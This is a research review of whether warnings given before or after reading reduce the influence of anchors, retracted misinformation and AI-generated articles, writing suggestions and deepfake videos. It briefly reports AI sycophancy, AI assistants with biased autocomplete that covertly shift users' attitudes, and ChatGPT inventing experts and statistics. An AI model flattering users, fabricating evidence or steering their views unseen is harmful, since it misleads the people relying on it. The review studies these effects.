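But the warnings may have reduced the anchor's influence. The students who estimated before reading a warning gave an average of 745, and they lowered their estimates significantly after reading one, though not to the level of the control group. Three groups learned the right direction before comparing the numbers, and their averages were 487, 501 and 539. If these groups would have averaged about 745 without a warning, between 51% and 61% of the anchor's influence remained. This calculation is rough because some students' enormous estimates distort the averages, which is why the researchers used logarithms in their tests.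 Still, the experiment could be described as showing either that the warnings failed or that they removed up to half of the anchor's influence.

The group with the wrong direction gave an average of 641, significantly higher than those three groups combined. Wilson and colleagues considered whether students were giving the answers the researchers seemed to want, but thought this unlikely because the answers were anonymous. The pattern fits the flexible correction model. People adjusted their answers in the direction their theory suggested, and those with the right theory didn't adjust far enough.

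The students' own reports help explain why. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant that the ID number had no effect, they gave an average of 5.2 for themselves and 5.5 for other people. The type of warning changed their ratings for other people but not for themselves. Even the students who reported no effect on themselves estimated 365 doctors, well above the control group's 219. An AI notice could fail in the same way if it persuades the patient that people in general believe chatbots too readily, but not that she does.

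Two of the other studies are relevant to her case. In one, 58 students could win dinner for two by giving the most accurate answer, but this incentive did not detectably reduce the anchor's effect. In another, with 116 students, an anchor influenced only those who knew little about the question. People often ask AI systems about things they know little about.

The students apparently could not believe that an ID number, which has nothing to do with doctors, had affected them. But an AI answer is at least meant to be relevant, so readers should find it easier to accept that it changed their minds.

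People may also adjust too little because a large adjustment feels extreme. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018, *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*) found that people were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was closer to the largest adjustment the question allowed. If so, a reader could know that she should make a large adjustment and still not make it.

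### Whether the source of the anchor matters

People generate some anchors themselves. For example, people asked at what temperature vodka freezes may start from the freezing point of water, which they know is too high, and adjust downwards. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, proposed that only this kind of anchor involves deliberate adjustment. They argued that a number supplied by someone else instead leads people to think of information consistent with it. They asked people at a Boston-area railway station six questions of each kind. Warnings and financial incentives changed the answers when people had generated their own anchors, but not when the researchers had supplied them.

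This would make warnings about AI less effective. The patient's summary came from an outside source, and it would remind her of whatever else she had heard about fat being unhealthy. To undo the summary's influence, she would have to correct for those thoughts as well as the claim itself.

However, the finding has not replicated well. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. In the failed one, Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) found evidence against warnings affecting how far people adjust from anchors they generate themselves. The evidence that warnings work for these anchors is therefore doubtful, which leaves little basis for contrasting them with the other kind.

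Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) explain the original pattern differently in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*. People who start from the freezing point of water know which way to adjust, whereas people given an arbitrary number may not know whether the true answer is higher or lower. In the studies, motivation to be accurate made people move further from both self-generated and provided anchors, but only when they were certain of the direction. On this view, a notice giving the likely direction of an AI system's errors would be more useful than one stating only that errors occur.

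### A reminder that reversed the effect

People mostly adjust too little for anchors. The classic evidence of overcorrection comes from priming, in which exposure to a word or idea affects how people judge something else soon afterwards. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* (Strack, Schwarz and colleagues, 1993), 83 students listened to tones and wrote down the word that came before each one. Some heard several words meaning "friendly" or "helpful", and others several meaning "dishonourable". They then spent some time picking out numbers divisible by 7.

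Half of the students next answered four questions about the tones and words, which reminded them of the first task without mentioning bias. Finally, all of them heard about Thomas, a research assistant who passes exam questions to a friend in danger of failing. This could seem either helpful or dishonest. These are the average ratings of how likeable he was, on a scale from 1 to 9:

| | Friendly words | Dishonourable words |
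|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |

Without the reminder, students judged Thomas in line with the words they had heard, which psychologists call assimilation. With the reminder, they judged him in the opposite direction, which is called contrast. Strack and colleagues had not predicted this reversal. They think the students suspected the words had affected them and overcorrected. The contrast also appeared when students rated Thomas on a scale from "dishonest" to "friendly/helpful", but not when they described him in their own words.

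Wilson and colleagues suggest that people overcorrect for primes and undercorrect for anchors because they have different theories about how each affects judgement. People may find it plausible that hearing "dishonourable" could affect their opinion of someone, but not that an ID number could change their estimate of how many doctors there are.

Strack and colleagues distinguish two ways of correcting a judgement. A person can recompute it from other information, leaving out the suspect part, or keep it and adjust the answer. Recomputing requires information that the influence has not touched, while adjusting requires a theory of how big the influence was. Adjusting also leaves the underlying impression of Thomas unchanged, so the original influence should still show up in related judgements, though they had only preliminary evidence for this. If they are right, the patient might tell a researcher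 that she doubts the summary and still plan her meals around it, and an experiment that asked only about her doubts would miss that effect.

The experiment is hard to rely on now. Each group had only about 20 students, and there was no group without primed words to show how far each rating had moved. Many psychologists also now doubt priming effects of this sort. In 2018, more than 20 laboratories jointly repeated a founding experiment in this field, by Srull and Wyer, in which hostile words had made people judge an ambiguous character as more hostile, and found an effect close to zero. If words like these barely change people's judgements, the contrast may have been due to chance, or the reminded students may have corrected for an influence that didn't exist.

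Evidence for overcorrection also comes from outside priming research. Strack and colleagues describe a mock trial by Hatvany and Strack (1980) in which jurors learned that some incriminating evidence was invalid. These jurors then judged the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen the evidence did, which shows overcorrection directly.

### The case that people correct well

Some of these failures may have more to do with the experiments than with people. People who don't know that a bias exists, or can't believe that it applies to them, see nothing to correct. They may do quite well when they can identify the influence and have a reason to care.

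Decent evidence supports this view. In Petty and colleagues' first experiment, a short instruction removed the difference between a speaker people liked and one they disliked. Wilson and colleagues, whose own results were discouraging, cite research by Gilbert, Giesler and Morris (1995) on how people judge their performance by comparing it with someone else's. People who realised that the comparison was irrelevant corrected for it adequately if they were motivated and had enough spare mental capacity. Simmons and colleagues found that motivated people adjusted further even from numbers that someone else had supplied, provided they knew which direction to adjust in. In Nadarevic and Aßfalg's study of repeated claims, a carefully explained warning reduced the truth effect without any sign of overcorrection.

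In most of these cases, though, people knew what to correct for, such as their feelings about a speaker. Readers warned that "AI can make mistakes" have to work out which part of the answer influenced them and how. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a more specific warning about sycophancy, which named the bias and its direction, though people still didn't know how much the chatbot had influenced them. The warning did not significantly change how right people thought they were, but the results were too imprecise to rule out a useful effect.

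The evidence for successful correction also varies in strength. Petty and colleagues did not include a group that read the speech knowing nothing about the speaker, so the two groups' judgements could have converged without either matching what readers would have concluded from the arguments alone. The optimistic view is probably right about biases that people can name and roughly measure, but general notices rarely enable readers to do both.

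### Reading first and correcting later

The patient could avoid the problem by not reading the summary, because there would then be no influence to estimate. People rarely protect themselves this way. In a passage reproduced in Bet On It's *Bias, Assent, and the Psychological Plausibility of Rational Irrationality*, Wilson and Brekke describe a view dating back to Descartes that people first understand a claim and then freely decide whether to accept it. If belief works like that, false information is harmless, because people can always reject it afterwards.

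The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed instead that people tend to believe whatever they understand, and have to make an effort to "unaccept" it once they have reason to think it false. If so, just reading a false claim is risky, because someone who is tired or distracted may never make that effort.

Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke point out that people can't observe what goes into their impressions. This helps explain why correcting afterwards seems good enough. A person who can't observe an influence has little reason to avoid it and will easily overrate her ability to remove it. In one of the anchoring studies, 79% of the students who had seen an ID number reported that it had no effect on them, yet they estimated 322 doctors, compared with 221 in the control group.

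A reader who avoids AI answers altogether also loses the right ones. She gives up less if she instead writes down her own view before she reads. If she rates the claim about fat 4 beforehand and 6 afterwards, she knows the direction and size of the shift, though she still has to find out whether the summary was right.

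## When does the timing of a warning matter in research on human messages?

Only readers can take the precaution of writing down a view before they read, while a company that shows a warning controls only its wording and timing. Timing made no detectable difference in the phone book anchoring experiment, but the anchor there was an ID number, which contains no claims to question. Psychologists were testing warnings about speeches, adverts and news reports, which do contain such claims, long before chatbots existed.

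### Warnings before a message

People can prepare for an argument they know is coming. In 1965, Jonathan Freedman and David Sears told high-school students that they would hear a talk on why teenagers should not drive. Students who learned this ten minutes ahead changed their minds less than students who had no time to prepare. The usual explanation is that people use the time to think of objections, which is called counterarguing.

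*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the research on such warnings in two meta-analyses. Warned people strengthened their own views and resisted when the topic mattered to them and had immediate consequences, or when they went on to hear the message. On topics that mattered less, they moved towards the message before hearing it. Wood and Quinn argue that a warning can threaten either a person's attitudes or her self-image. Someone who expects to lose an argument about a minor topic may agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible when she is persuaded.

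These results offer only limited encouragement in the patient's case. She cares about dietary fat, but she asked an AI system because she had no firm view on it, so she has little to defend. The students also knew which side the speaker would take, whereas the warning "AI can make mistakes" doesn't indicate what the answer will recommend, so the patient can't prepare objections to it.

A warning might make people read more carefully. The best evidence for this comes from research on eyewitness memory. Researchers show people an event, such as a staged crime, then give them a written account containing false details, and then test their memory of the event. People often report the false details as things they saw, which psychologists call the misinformation effect. In 1982, Edith Greene, Marlene Flynn and Elizabeth Loftus found that people resisted the false details better if a warning came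 immediately before the written account. These people also read the account more slowly, which suggests they were checking it against what they remembered.

Other researchers study whether a claim still influences people after someone withdraws it. The standard task comes from a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018) repeated it online with 78 people. Participants read 15 short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse. The sixth message implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders played a part. For some participants, the thirteenth message corrects this by stating that the warehouse contained no such materials. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the fumes. An answer that blames exploding gas cylinders counts as relying on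 the misinformation, but one that mentions only "a lot of flammable things in the shop" does not.

In this replication, the correction clearly made people less likely to blame the paint and gas. But in studies with a comparison group that never read about the paint and gas, people who read the correction usually still mention them more often. This is called the continued influence effect, and it occurs even in people who remember the correction.

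Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested whether a warning at the start could prevent the continued influence effect. A specific warning, which explained the effect in detail, reduced people's reliance on the retracted information but did not eliminate it. A general warning, which reminded people that the media do not always check facts before publishing them, was less effective. Combining the specific warning with a plausible alternative explanation of the event reduced the effect further, but some of it remained.

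The general warning in this experiment is the most similar to a notice under a chat window, and it had the weakest effect. Its readers also received a later message telling them exactly which claim was wrong, which the patient does not get.

Protection given before people see misinformation can last if it includes more than a warning. Maertens and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, studied inoculation, in which people learn in advance how a particular piece of misinformation could mislead them. In one study, people read an inoculation message and then, immediately or about 10 or 30 days later, saw a petition that falsely suggested scientists disagree about the human causes of global warming. The researchers concluded that written inoculation can remain effective for a month. But the people who write the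 message have to know what misinformation readers will see.

### Cues after a message

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The film had a larger effect on the soldiers' opinions after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's team called this delayed increase the sleeper effect.

Their eventual explanation was that a discounting cue, such as an untrustworthy source, at first reduces the influence of a persuasive message, but over time people stop associating the cue with the message. They may still be able to name the source if asked, but they no longer think of it when they think about the topic.

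*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes the effect as notoriously difficult to obtain or replicate. In the paper's own experiments, it appeared mostly when the cue came after the message. The paper suggests that the message and the cue act like two opposing messages, and that the influence of whichever comes first fades more slowly.

Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 data sets from 24 reports. On average, people who had received a discounting cue became more persuaded over time by 0.08 standard deviations, but people who had read no message moved by the same amount, so the overall average shows no real delayed increase.

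It does show that the effect of a cue wears off. Over time, agreement fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people given a reason to trust the message, but did not fall among people given a reason to distrust it. The gap between the two groups shrank by about 0.29. A warning could lose its benefit in the same way, without anyone becoming more persuaded, if unwarned readers forget more of what had convinced them.

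A real increase did appear under particular conditions. The figures below are changes in persuasion among people who received a discounting cue, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message shown once | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.09) | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) |
| Message repeated | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.05) | 0.24 (0.15 to 0.33) |
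| Readers knew little or a moderate amount | −0.06 (−0.15 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) |
| Readers knew a lot | 0.02 (−0.08 to 0.12) | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| Topic had consequences for readers | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.07) | 0.26 (0.16 to 0.36) |

When the cue came before the message, persuasion did not detectably change over time for any of these readers. When it came afterwards, persuasion grew by about a quarter of a standard deviation among people who had the ability or motivation to think about the message. Kumkale and Albarracín propose that these people take in the arguments properly before they learn of a reason to doubt them. The cue then suppresses the arguments' effect for a while, but the arguments are easier to remember than the cue.

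Few people in these studies remembered the cue. Eleven of the data sets recorded how many participants could recall or recognise it at the later test. The figure was never above 8.4% when the cue came after the message, and it was 8% and 36% in the only two of these data sets where the cue came first. Persuasion tended to grow more when fewer people remembered the cue.

A late cue may still work better at first. Immediately after the cue, attentive readers who received it after the message were only 0.11 standard deviations more persuaded than people who had read no message. The figure was 0.29 for the other conditions, which pooled readers who received the cue early with less attentive readers who received it late. This difference is of borderline statistical significance. If it is real, a warning after the message could do better than a warning before it in an immediate test, but worse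 a few weeks later.

These results apply less clearly to general warnings than to corrections. The increase over time was 0.22 when the cue was a disclaimer, but only 0.02 when it was a source of doubtful credibility. The disclaimers typically declared that the message's conclusion was false. They also always came after the message, which accounts for some of the difference, but even when a doubtful source was revealed at the end, the increase was only 0.09, with a confidence interval that included zero. A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is more like a doubtful source than a disclaimer of this kind. The typical study was also small, with a median of 27 people receiving the discounting cue, and most participants were students.

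### Witnesses who saw the event themselves

Warnings after exposure have a better record in eyewitness research. Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay (2014) combined 25 studies in which people read a misleading account and then learned, before the memory test, that the account might contain errors. On average, these warnings cut the misinformation effect to less than half its original size (residual influence below 50%). The most thorough warnings, which explained how the experiment had misled participants, nearly eliminated the effect.

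Unlike readers of the warehouse story, witnesses saw the event, so when they learn that the written account is unreliable, they can try to answer from their own memory. Strack and colleagues would call this recomputing a judgement. Greene's forewarned readers could use their memories in the same way while they read.

The patient has no memory of the correct advice to return to. Someone who asks an AI system to summarise a meeting she attended can respond to a warning by thinking back to what she heard. But eyewitness researchers measure whether people recall details correctly, such as which road sign stood at a junction. A person might recall the details of the meeting correctly and still accept the summary's account of who was being unreasonable.

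### Learning the truth after making a judgement

A reader may already have drawn a conclusion by the time a warning arrives. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) tested what happens when the evidence for a conclusion is later completely discredited. They asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them false feedback as they went along. Some heard that they were right 24 times out of 25, and others that they were right only 10 times. The researchers then admitted that they had decided the scores in advance, regardless of how well anyone did.

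People told they had succeeded kept rating their ability higher than people told they had failed. Psychologists call this belief perseverance. One explanation is that people look for reasons for a result as soon as they hear it. A woman who thinks she scored 24 might recall that her friends always confide in her, and this memory still seems relevant after she learns that the score was invented. Similarly, the patient might remember feeling ill after a fatty meal and treat that as support for the summary's advice.

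In a second experiment, some people were told that the feedback was false and also how first impressions can survive after the evidence for them has gone. This fuller "process" debriefing generally removed their mistaken beliefs about their own ability.

This is the most hopeful result for warnings that come after a judgement, but it depended on unusually favourable conditions. The researcher had caused the error, knew exactly what it was, and explained it in person. Even the ordinary debriefing was far stronger than a chatbot notice, because participants learned that the evidence was worthless, not just that it might be. It still left part of the influence in place.

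### Why a withdrawn claim keeps its influence

Two main explanations of the continued influence effect make different predictions about timing. According to the model-updating account, readers build a mental model of an event from the text and their own inferences. In the warehouse story, the paint and gas explain the explosions, the smoke and the speed of the fire. Removing them leaves a gap, so readers revise the model incompletely. Supplying another cause, such as arson, usually helps, although Connor Desai and Reimers' small replication was inconclusive about whether this works better than a plain correction.

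According to the retrieval account, readers store both the claim and its retraction. The claim comes to mind automatically when they answer a question, while recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. In support of this account, researchers have found that a retracted claim continues to influence readers more strongly when it is more familiar.

Both explanations could be true, but they have different implications for late warnings. If the problem lies in retrieval, a reader should be able to use a warning that comes at any time before she answers. If it lies in the mental model, she needs the warning while she is building the model.

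Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, tested this with 435 people. Participants read a report about dead fish near a waterworks. A man named in the report claimed that a pharmaceutical company had dumped toxic waste in the river, and another man later said there was no evidence of this. Each man was described as either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had spread false information. Some participants read this description just before the man's statement. The others read it only after reading the statement and answering nine questions about what they thought was going on. About 45 minutes later, everyone rated how far they agreed with the accusation and with conclusions that followed from it.

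Participants who knew in advance that the accuser was unreliable agreed with the accusation less than those who knew he was reliable, and by conventional standards the effect was large. Among participants who found out afterwards, his reliability made no detectable difference. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about six times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The reliability of the man who withdrew the accusation also made a detectable difference only when participants knew about it in advance.

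Before they learned anything about the accuser, participants in the late group believed him about as much as the other participants believed the reliable journalist. Kumkale and Albarracín similarly found that messages with no information about their source were as persuasive as messages from credible sources. People seem to trust a source until they have a reason not to, so a late warning lets an unreliable source influence them first.

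This is the clearest evidence that a general reason for doubt should come before the message, but it comes from a single story. Before participants learned who had made the accusation, the nine questions also made them think about it harder than most readers would. Hey and colleagues did not test whether participants in the late group still remembered the descriptions, so they could not entirely rule out forgetting. Some results also don't fit the model-updating account neatly. People's original understanding of the event still predicted their final answers, even after allowing for their revised understanding, as if they had kept both versions.

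Readers seem to notice retractions. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 74 students as they read short news articles, and found that the students put extra effort into reading the corrective information. They read faster overall when the correction repeated the original claim. The researchers suggest that a reminder helps people connect the correction to the claim. A notice that doesn't mention a particular claim lacks this reminder.

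Explaining where a false claim came from doesn't seem to make a correction much more effective. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, presented the warehouse story to 365 people as a series of tweets. Some read a plain correction, while others also learned that the false claim had been a lie or an honest mistake. All three corrections reduced reliance on the claim, with no detectable difference between them. A second experiment gave the same result. The process debriefing in Ross's study and the specific warning in Ecker's instead explained how false beliefs persist. An AI notice explaining that language models predict likely words may therefore be less effective than one explaining why readers keep believing an answer after they have reason to doubt it, though these experiments did not compare the two.

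### Verdicts on individual claims

The evidence so far mostly favours warning people early, but Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, found that warning them later worked better. In two experiments, 2,683 people read true and false headlines from social media. Depending on the group, a tag saying "true" or "false" appeared before, alongside or just after each headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the accuracy of the same headlines without tags.

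Tags shown after the headlines reduced misjudgements by about 25% compared with the control group, while tags shown alongside the headlines reduced them by 9% and tags shown before by 6%. The experiment included true headlines as well as false ones, so people got better at telling them apart rather than just becoming more suspicious. Brashier and her colleagues suggest that a tag shown afterwards acts as feedback, because people have already formed an impression of whether the headline is true, and finding out whether they were right helps them remember the answer.

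In *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues (2022) also found that refuting misinformation afterwards generally worked better than refuting it in advance, although both helped.

The advantage of late verdicts is not settled, however. Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, tested three kinds of label on false political headlines with 541 people. A warning shown before the headline was very effective at first. Two weeks later, belief in the headlines was high again whichever label people had seen, and the early warning was only slightly more effective than the others. The sleeper effect would predict that late labels lose their influence, but the early warning lost most of its influence too.

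The results are easier to reconcile if general warnings work differently from verdicts on particular claims. A general warning contains no information about any one claim, so it can only help by changing how people read or by prompting them to draw on something else they know. If it comes after they have finished reading, it can help only in the second way. A reader who, unlike the eyewitnesses, has no knowledge of her own to draw on then has to guess how much to adjust.

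A verdict gives people the answer, so they can benefit from it without reading any differently, but they need to remember which claim it applied to. "False" means little to readers who haven't seen the headline yet, and they may stop paying attention to a headline they already know is false. Once they have read the headline and formed an opinion, they can connect the verdict to the claim and to what they thought of it.

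This explanation fits most of the evidence, but it combines results from different tasks. Brashier's participants saw single headlines and waited a week, whereas Hey's read a connected story and waited 45 minutes. A proper test would compare general warnings with verdicts, with each tested before and after the same message. None of these experiments made that comparison.

If the explanation is right, a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" works best above the answer, where the patient sees it before she starts reading. If someone has found a specific error, such as advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat, it would be best to correct it after she has read it.

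## Do warnings before or after exposure protect against AI text and video?

In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested warnings about AI-generated articles, writing suggestions and videos. Few set out to compare warnings given before exposure with warnings given after, and their results differ widely. A warning about a biased writing assistant made no detectable difference, while a warning about a fake video removed more than half of the video's influence.

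### Knowing that a machine wrote the text

An AI label gives readers less information than any other warning. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an "expert AI model" had written the message, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

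The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. With the AI label, they moved views 0.11 points more than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed only about 18% of the average shift. This null result is more informative than the one for warnings about sycophancy because the interval includes only small effects. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, compared with 92% across the AI and human labels combined.

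However, the experiment did not test a warning about unreliability, because the label did not mention errors. If anything, the word "expert" would have made the message seem more credible. The researchers had also corrected factual mistakes in the messages by hand, so ignoring the label was not an error of judgement.

Labels seem to matter more for pictures than for written arguments. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A plausible reason is that a photograph is evidence only if it is genuine, while the quality of an argument, such as one for paying student athletes, doesn't depend on who wrote it. If so, warnings should also reduce the influence of fabricated evidence more than that of arguments.

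### The chatbot notice and a longer warning

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) directly tested the notice that ChatGPT displays. They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They chose this topic because most people have heard of it but know little about it and have no firm views on it.

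Their first experiment had 603 American participants in six groups of about 100. A control group read an unrelated article about a retiring radio host. The other five groups read the economics article, which carried the byline of either ChatGPT or a fictional human author. Three of the groups that saw the ChatGPT byline also read something else:

- a passage before the article praising AI systems
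- a 174-word passage before the article explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make false claims
- the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." after the article

After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and answered questions about their trust in AI-generated information.

The article made people more favourable to trickle-down economics, and the byline made no detectable difference. The critical passage lowered trust in AI, but neither the passage nor the notice detectably reduced the article's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues found similar results for their warnings about sycophancy.

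Spearing and colleagues suggest that the participants became more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the article. They therefore added a correction in their second experiment, which had 620 participants. They also used a new article, for which ChatGPT invented experts, statistics and quotations. One of its claims rested on a fictional professor's research at a fictional conference. The new critical passage was longer, at 301 words, and explained that AI tools can make up this kind of evidence.

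The 77-word correction came after the article. It told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect, and it summarised some criticisms of the theory. It did not go through the article's claims one by one. Some participants read only the critical passage, some only the correction, and some both.

The correction significantly reduced the article's influence (p = 0.008), but the passage did not (p = 0.071). Only participants who read both the correction and the passage gave answers that did not differ significantly from the control group's. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

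It would be easy to conclude that warning people about AI fails and correcting the claims works. But the two groups did not differ reliably from each other (p = 0.41), and 0.071 is only just on the wrong side of the usual threshold. The paper's test statistics allow a rough calculation of how much influence remained. With groups of equal size, the square root of each F statistic is proportional to the difference between two averages, so dividing one root by another gives the residual influence:

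| Treatment | Residual influence | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: notice after the article | 90% | 47% to 133% |
| Experiment 1: passage before the article | 89% | 46% to 132% |
| Experiment 2: passage before the article | 70% | 38% to 102% |
| Experiment 2: correction after the article | 57% | 25% to 89% |
| Experiment 2: both | 24% | −8% to 56% |

The ranges are only approximate, because they treat the article's own effect as exactly known, but they are wide enough to matter. The ChatGPT notice could have removed half of the article's influence or increased it by a third. In the paper's Bayesian analysis, the data were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one, but that ratio depends on the effect size assumed for a working notice. The conclusion that the passage and correction together eliminated the article's influence is also too strong,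 since more than half of it might have remained.

In the second experiment, the passage removed about 30% of the influence, the correction about 43%, and the two together about 76%, which is close to the sum of the separate effects. The simplest reading is that each text reduced the influence, though the experiment was too small to establish this for the passage alone.

The passage may also have worked better in the second experiment than in the first because the article was different. The first article was an argument, which readers could find convincing without trusting ChatGPT. The second relied on invented research, and the passage gave readers a reason to disregard research cited by an AI. But the second passage was longer and more detailed, and the difference between 89% and 70% could be due to chance.

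### When people can check for themselves

If warned readers fail because they lack the knowledge to use a warning, the same warning should help more when they can see the right answer for themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a task of this kind. Participants played clinicians and used a simple rule to decide whether tissue samples showed signs of a fictional disease. In one version, a sample was positive if it contained more dark cells than light ones. An AI system gave recommendations on 60 samples and made systematic errors, which participants could notice by looking at the sample. They then classified 25 more without help, so the researchers could see whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

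In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased reduced how much of the bias participants acquired. A third experiment, with 243 people, included a group that worked without AI from the start. The warning again gave some protection, but participants with AI support still made more errors than those without it.

So a general warning can work even when it doesn't identify a particular mistake. But these participants could look at the tissue sample themselves, just as the eyewitnesses in the misinformation studies could draw on their own memories. The patient reading about pancreatic cancer has no tissue sample to look at. The warning also only partly helped the participants, even though they had the sample and most people could do the task well unaided.

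### Suggestions that arrive while people write

The most discouraging result comes from a task in which people wrote with AI instead of reading what it had written. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., Science Advances, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote a short essay in a simple word processor while the AI suggested continuations of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing Tab (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

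In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group had no help, and another received AI suggestions that favoured testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but got no suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about testing, mixed in with questions on other topics to disguise the purpose of the study.

People who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Views also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list, which suggests that people were responding to more than the arguments themselves.

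The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's views moved. The views of people who saw the AI's biased suggestions again shifted towards its position, while the control group's did not. Most people who saw the suggestions thought the AI was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

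The researchers warned some participants about the bias in the AI's suggestions before they wrote, and told others about it immediately afterwards. They had expected this to help, because so few people in the first experiment had noticed the bias. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped". The team's preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that neither warning reduced the suggestions' influence.

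These accounts do not include estimates or confidence intervals for the warned groups, so the result is hard to assess. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the warnings did not make "any dent" in the shift, but also made the weaker claim that they did not "reliably" reduce it. With 1,097 people spread over several conditions, the study could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter in the shift.

However, writing might be harder to discount than reading, for good reasons. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, because the inconsistency is uncomfortable. They may infer their beliefs from their own essay. Or writing in favour of one side may bring that side's arguments to mind more easily when they give their opinion in the survey.

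In all three cases, the warning discredits the AI, but the AI influences writers through their own words. Suppose a writer accepts an AI's suggestion that tests help teachers identify struggling pupils, then adds an example from her own school. If she later learns that the AI was biased, she may give its suggestion less weight, but she has no reason to doubt her example. The participants in Ross's experiment with suicide notes may have kept believing in their ability for a similar reason.

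A writer who works with AI also has difficulty estimating how much to correct, because her page mixes her ideas with the AI's, whereas a reader can look back at an AI article to see what it said. Marks and Arkes found that people are worse at disregarding information when they confuse its source.

This explanation remains a conjecture. The experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and the results for people who accepted no suggestions are hard to explain by authorship, although the suggestions may still have steered what they chose to write. The comparison with the list was in the first experiment and the warnings were in the second. To show that writing makes warnings less effective, researchers would have to warn both people who read the list and people who wrote with the suggestions, then compare the two groups.

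### Videos that viewers know to be fake

Warnings have worked better against deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered videos of people appearing to say or do things they never did. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made fake confessions for three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. All the warnings came before the video.

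In the first two experiments of Clark and Lewandowsky's *Seeing is Believing*, participants а fictional local official called John Carter seems to have been filmed secretly in a bar. He admits taking a bribe and says the cash is in a safety deposit box in Jersey. An actor recorded the scene, and the researchers used software to replace his face with another actor's. In a control version, noise from a slot machine drowns out the incriminating words. The supplement contains the full script.

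Some viewers first read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Others read a general warning that deepfake videos exist. Both warnings came with a short explanation of what deepfakes are. Afterwards, viewers rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say.

The second experiment had all the groups needed to measure residual influence. The control group's average was −0.29, and these were the others:

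| | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

For the deepfake, residual influence was 42% after the general warning and 37% after the specific one. Each warning removed around 60% of the video's effect, more than any intervention in the AI article experiments except the passage and correction combined. The groups had only 34 to 48 people each, and the 37% could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 66%. But some influence remained. In the first experiment, which had no unwarned deepfake group, viewers who read the specific warning averaged 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group.

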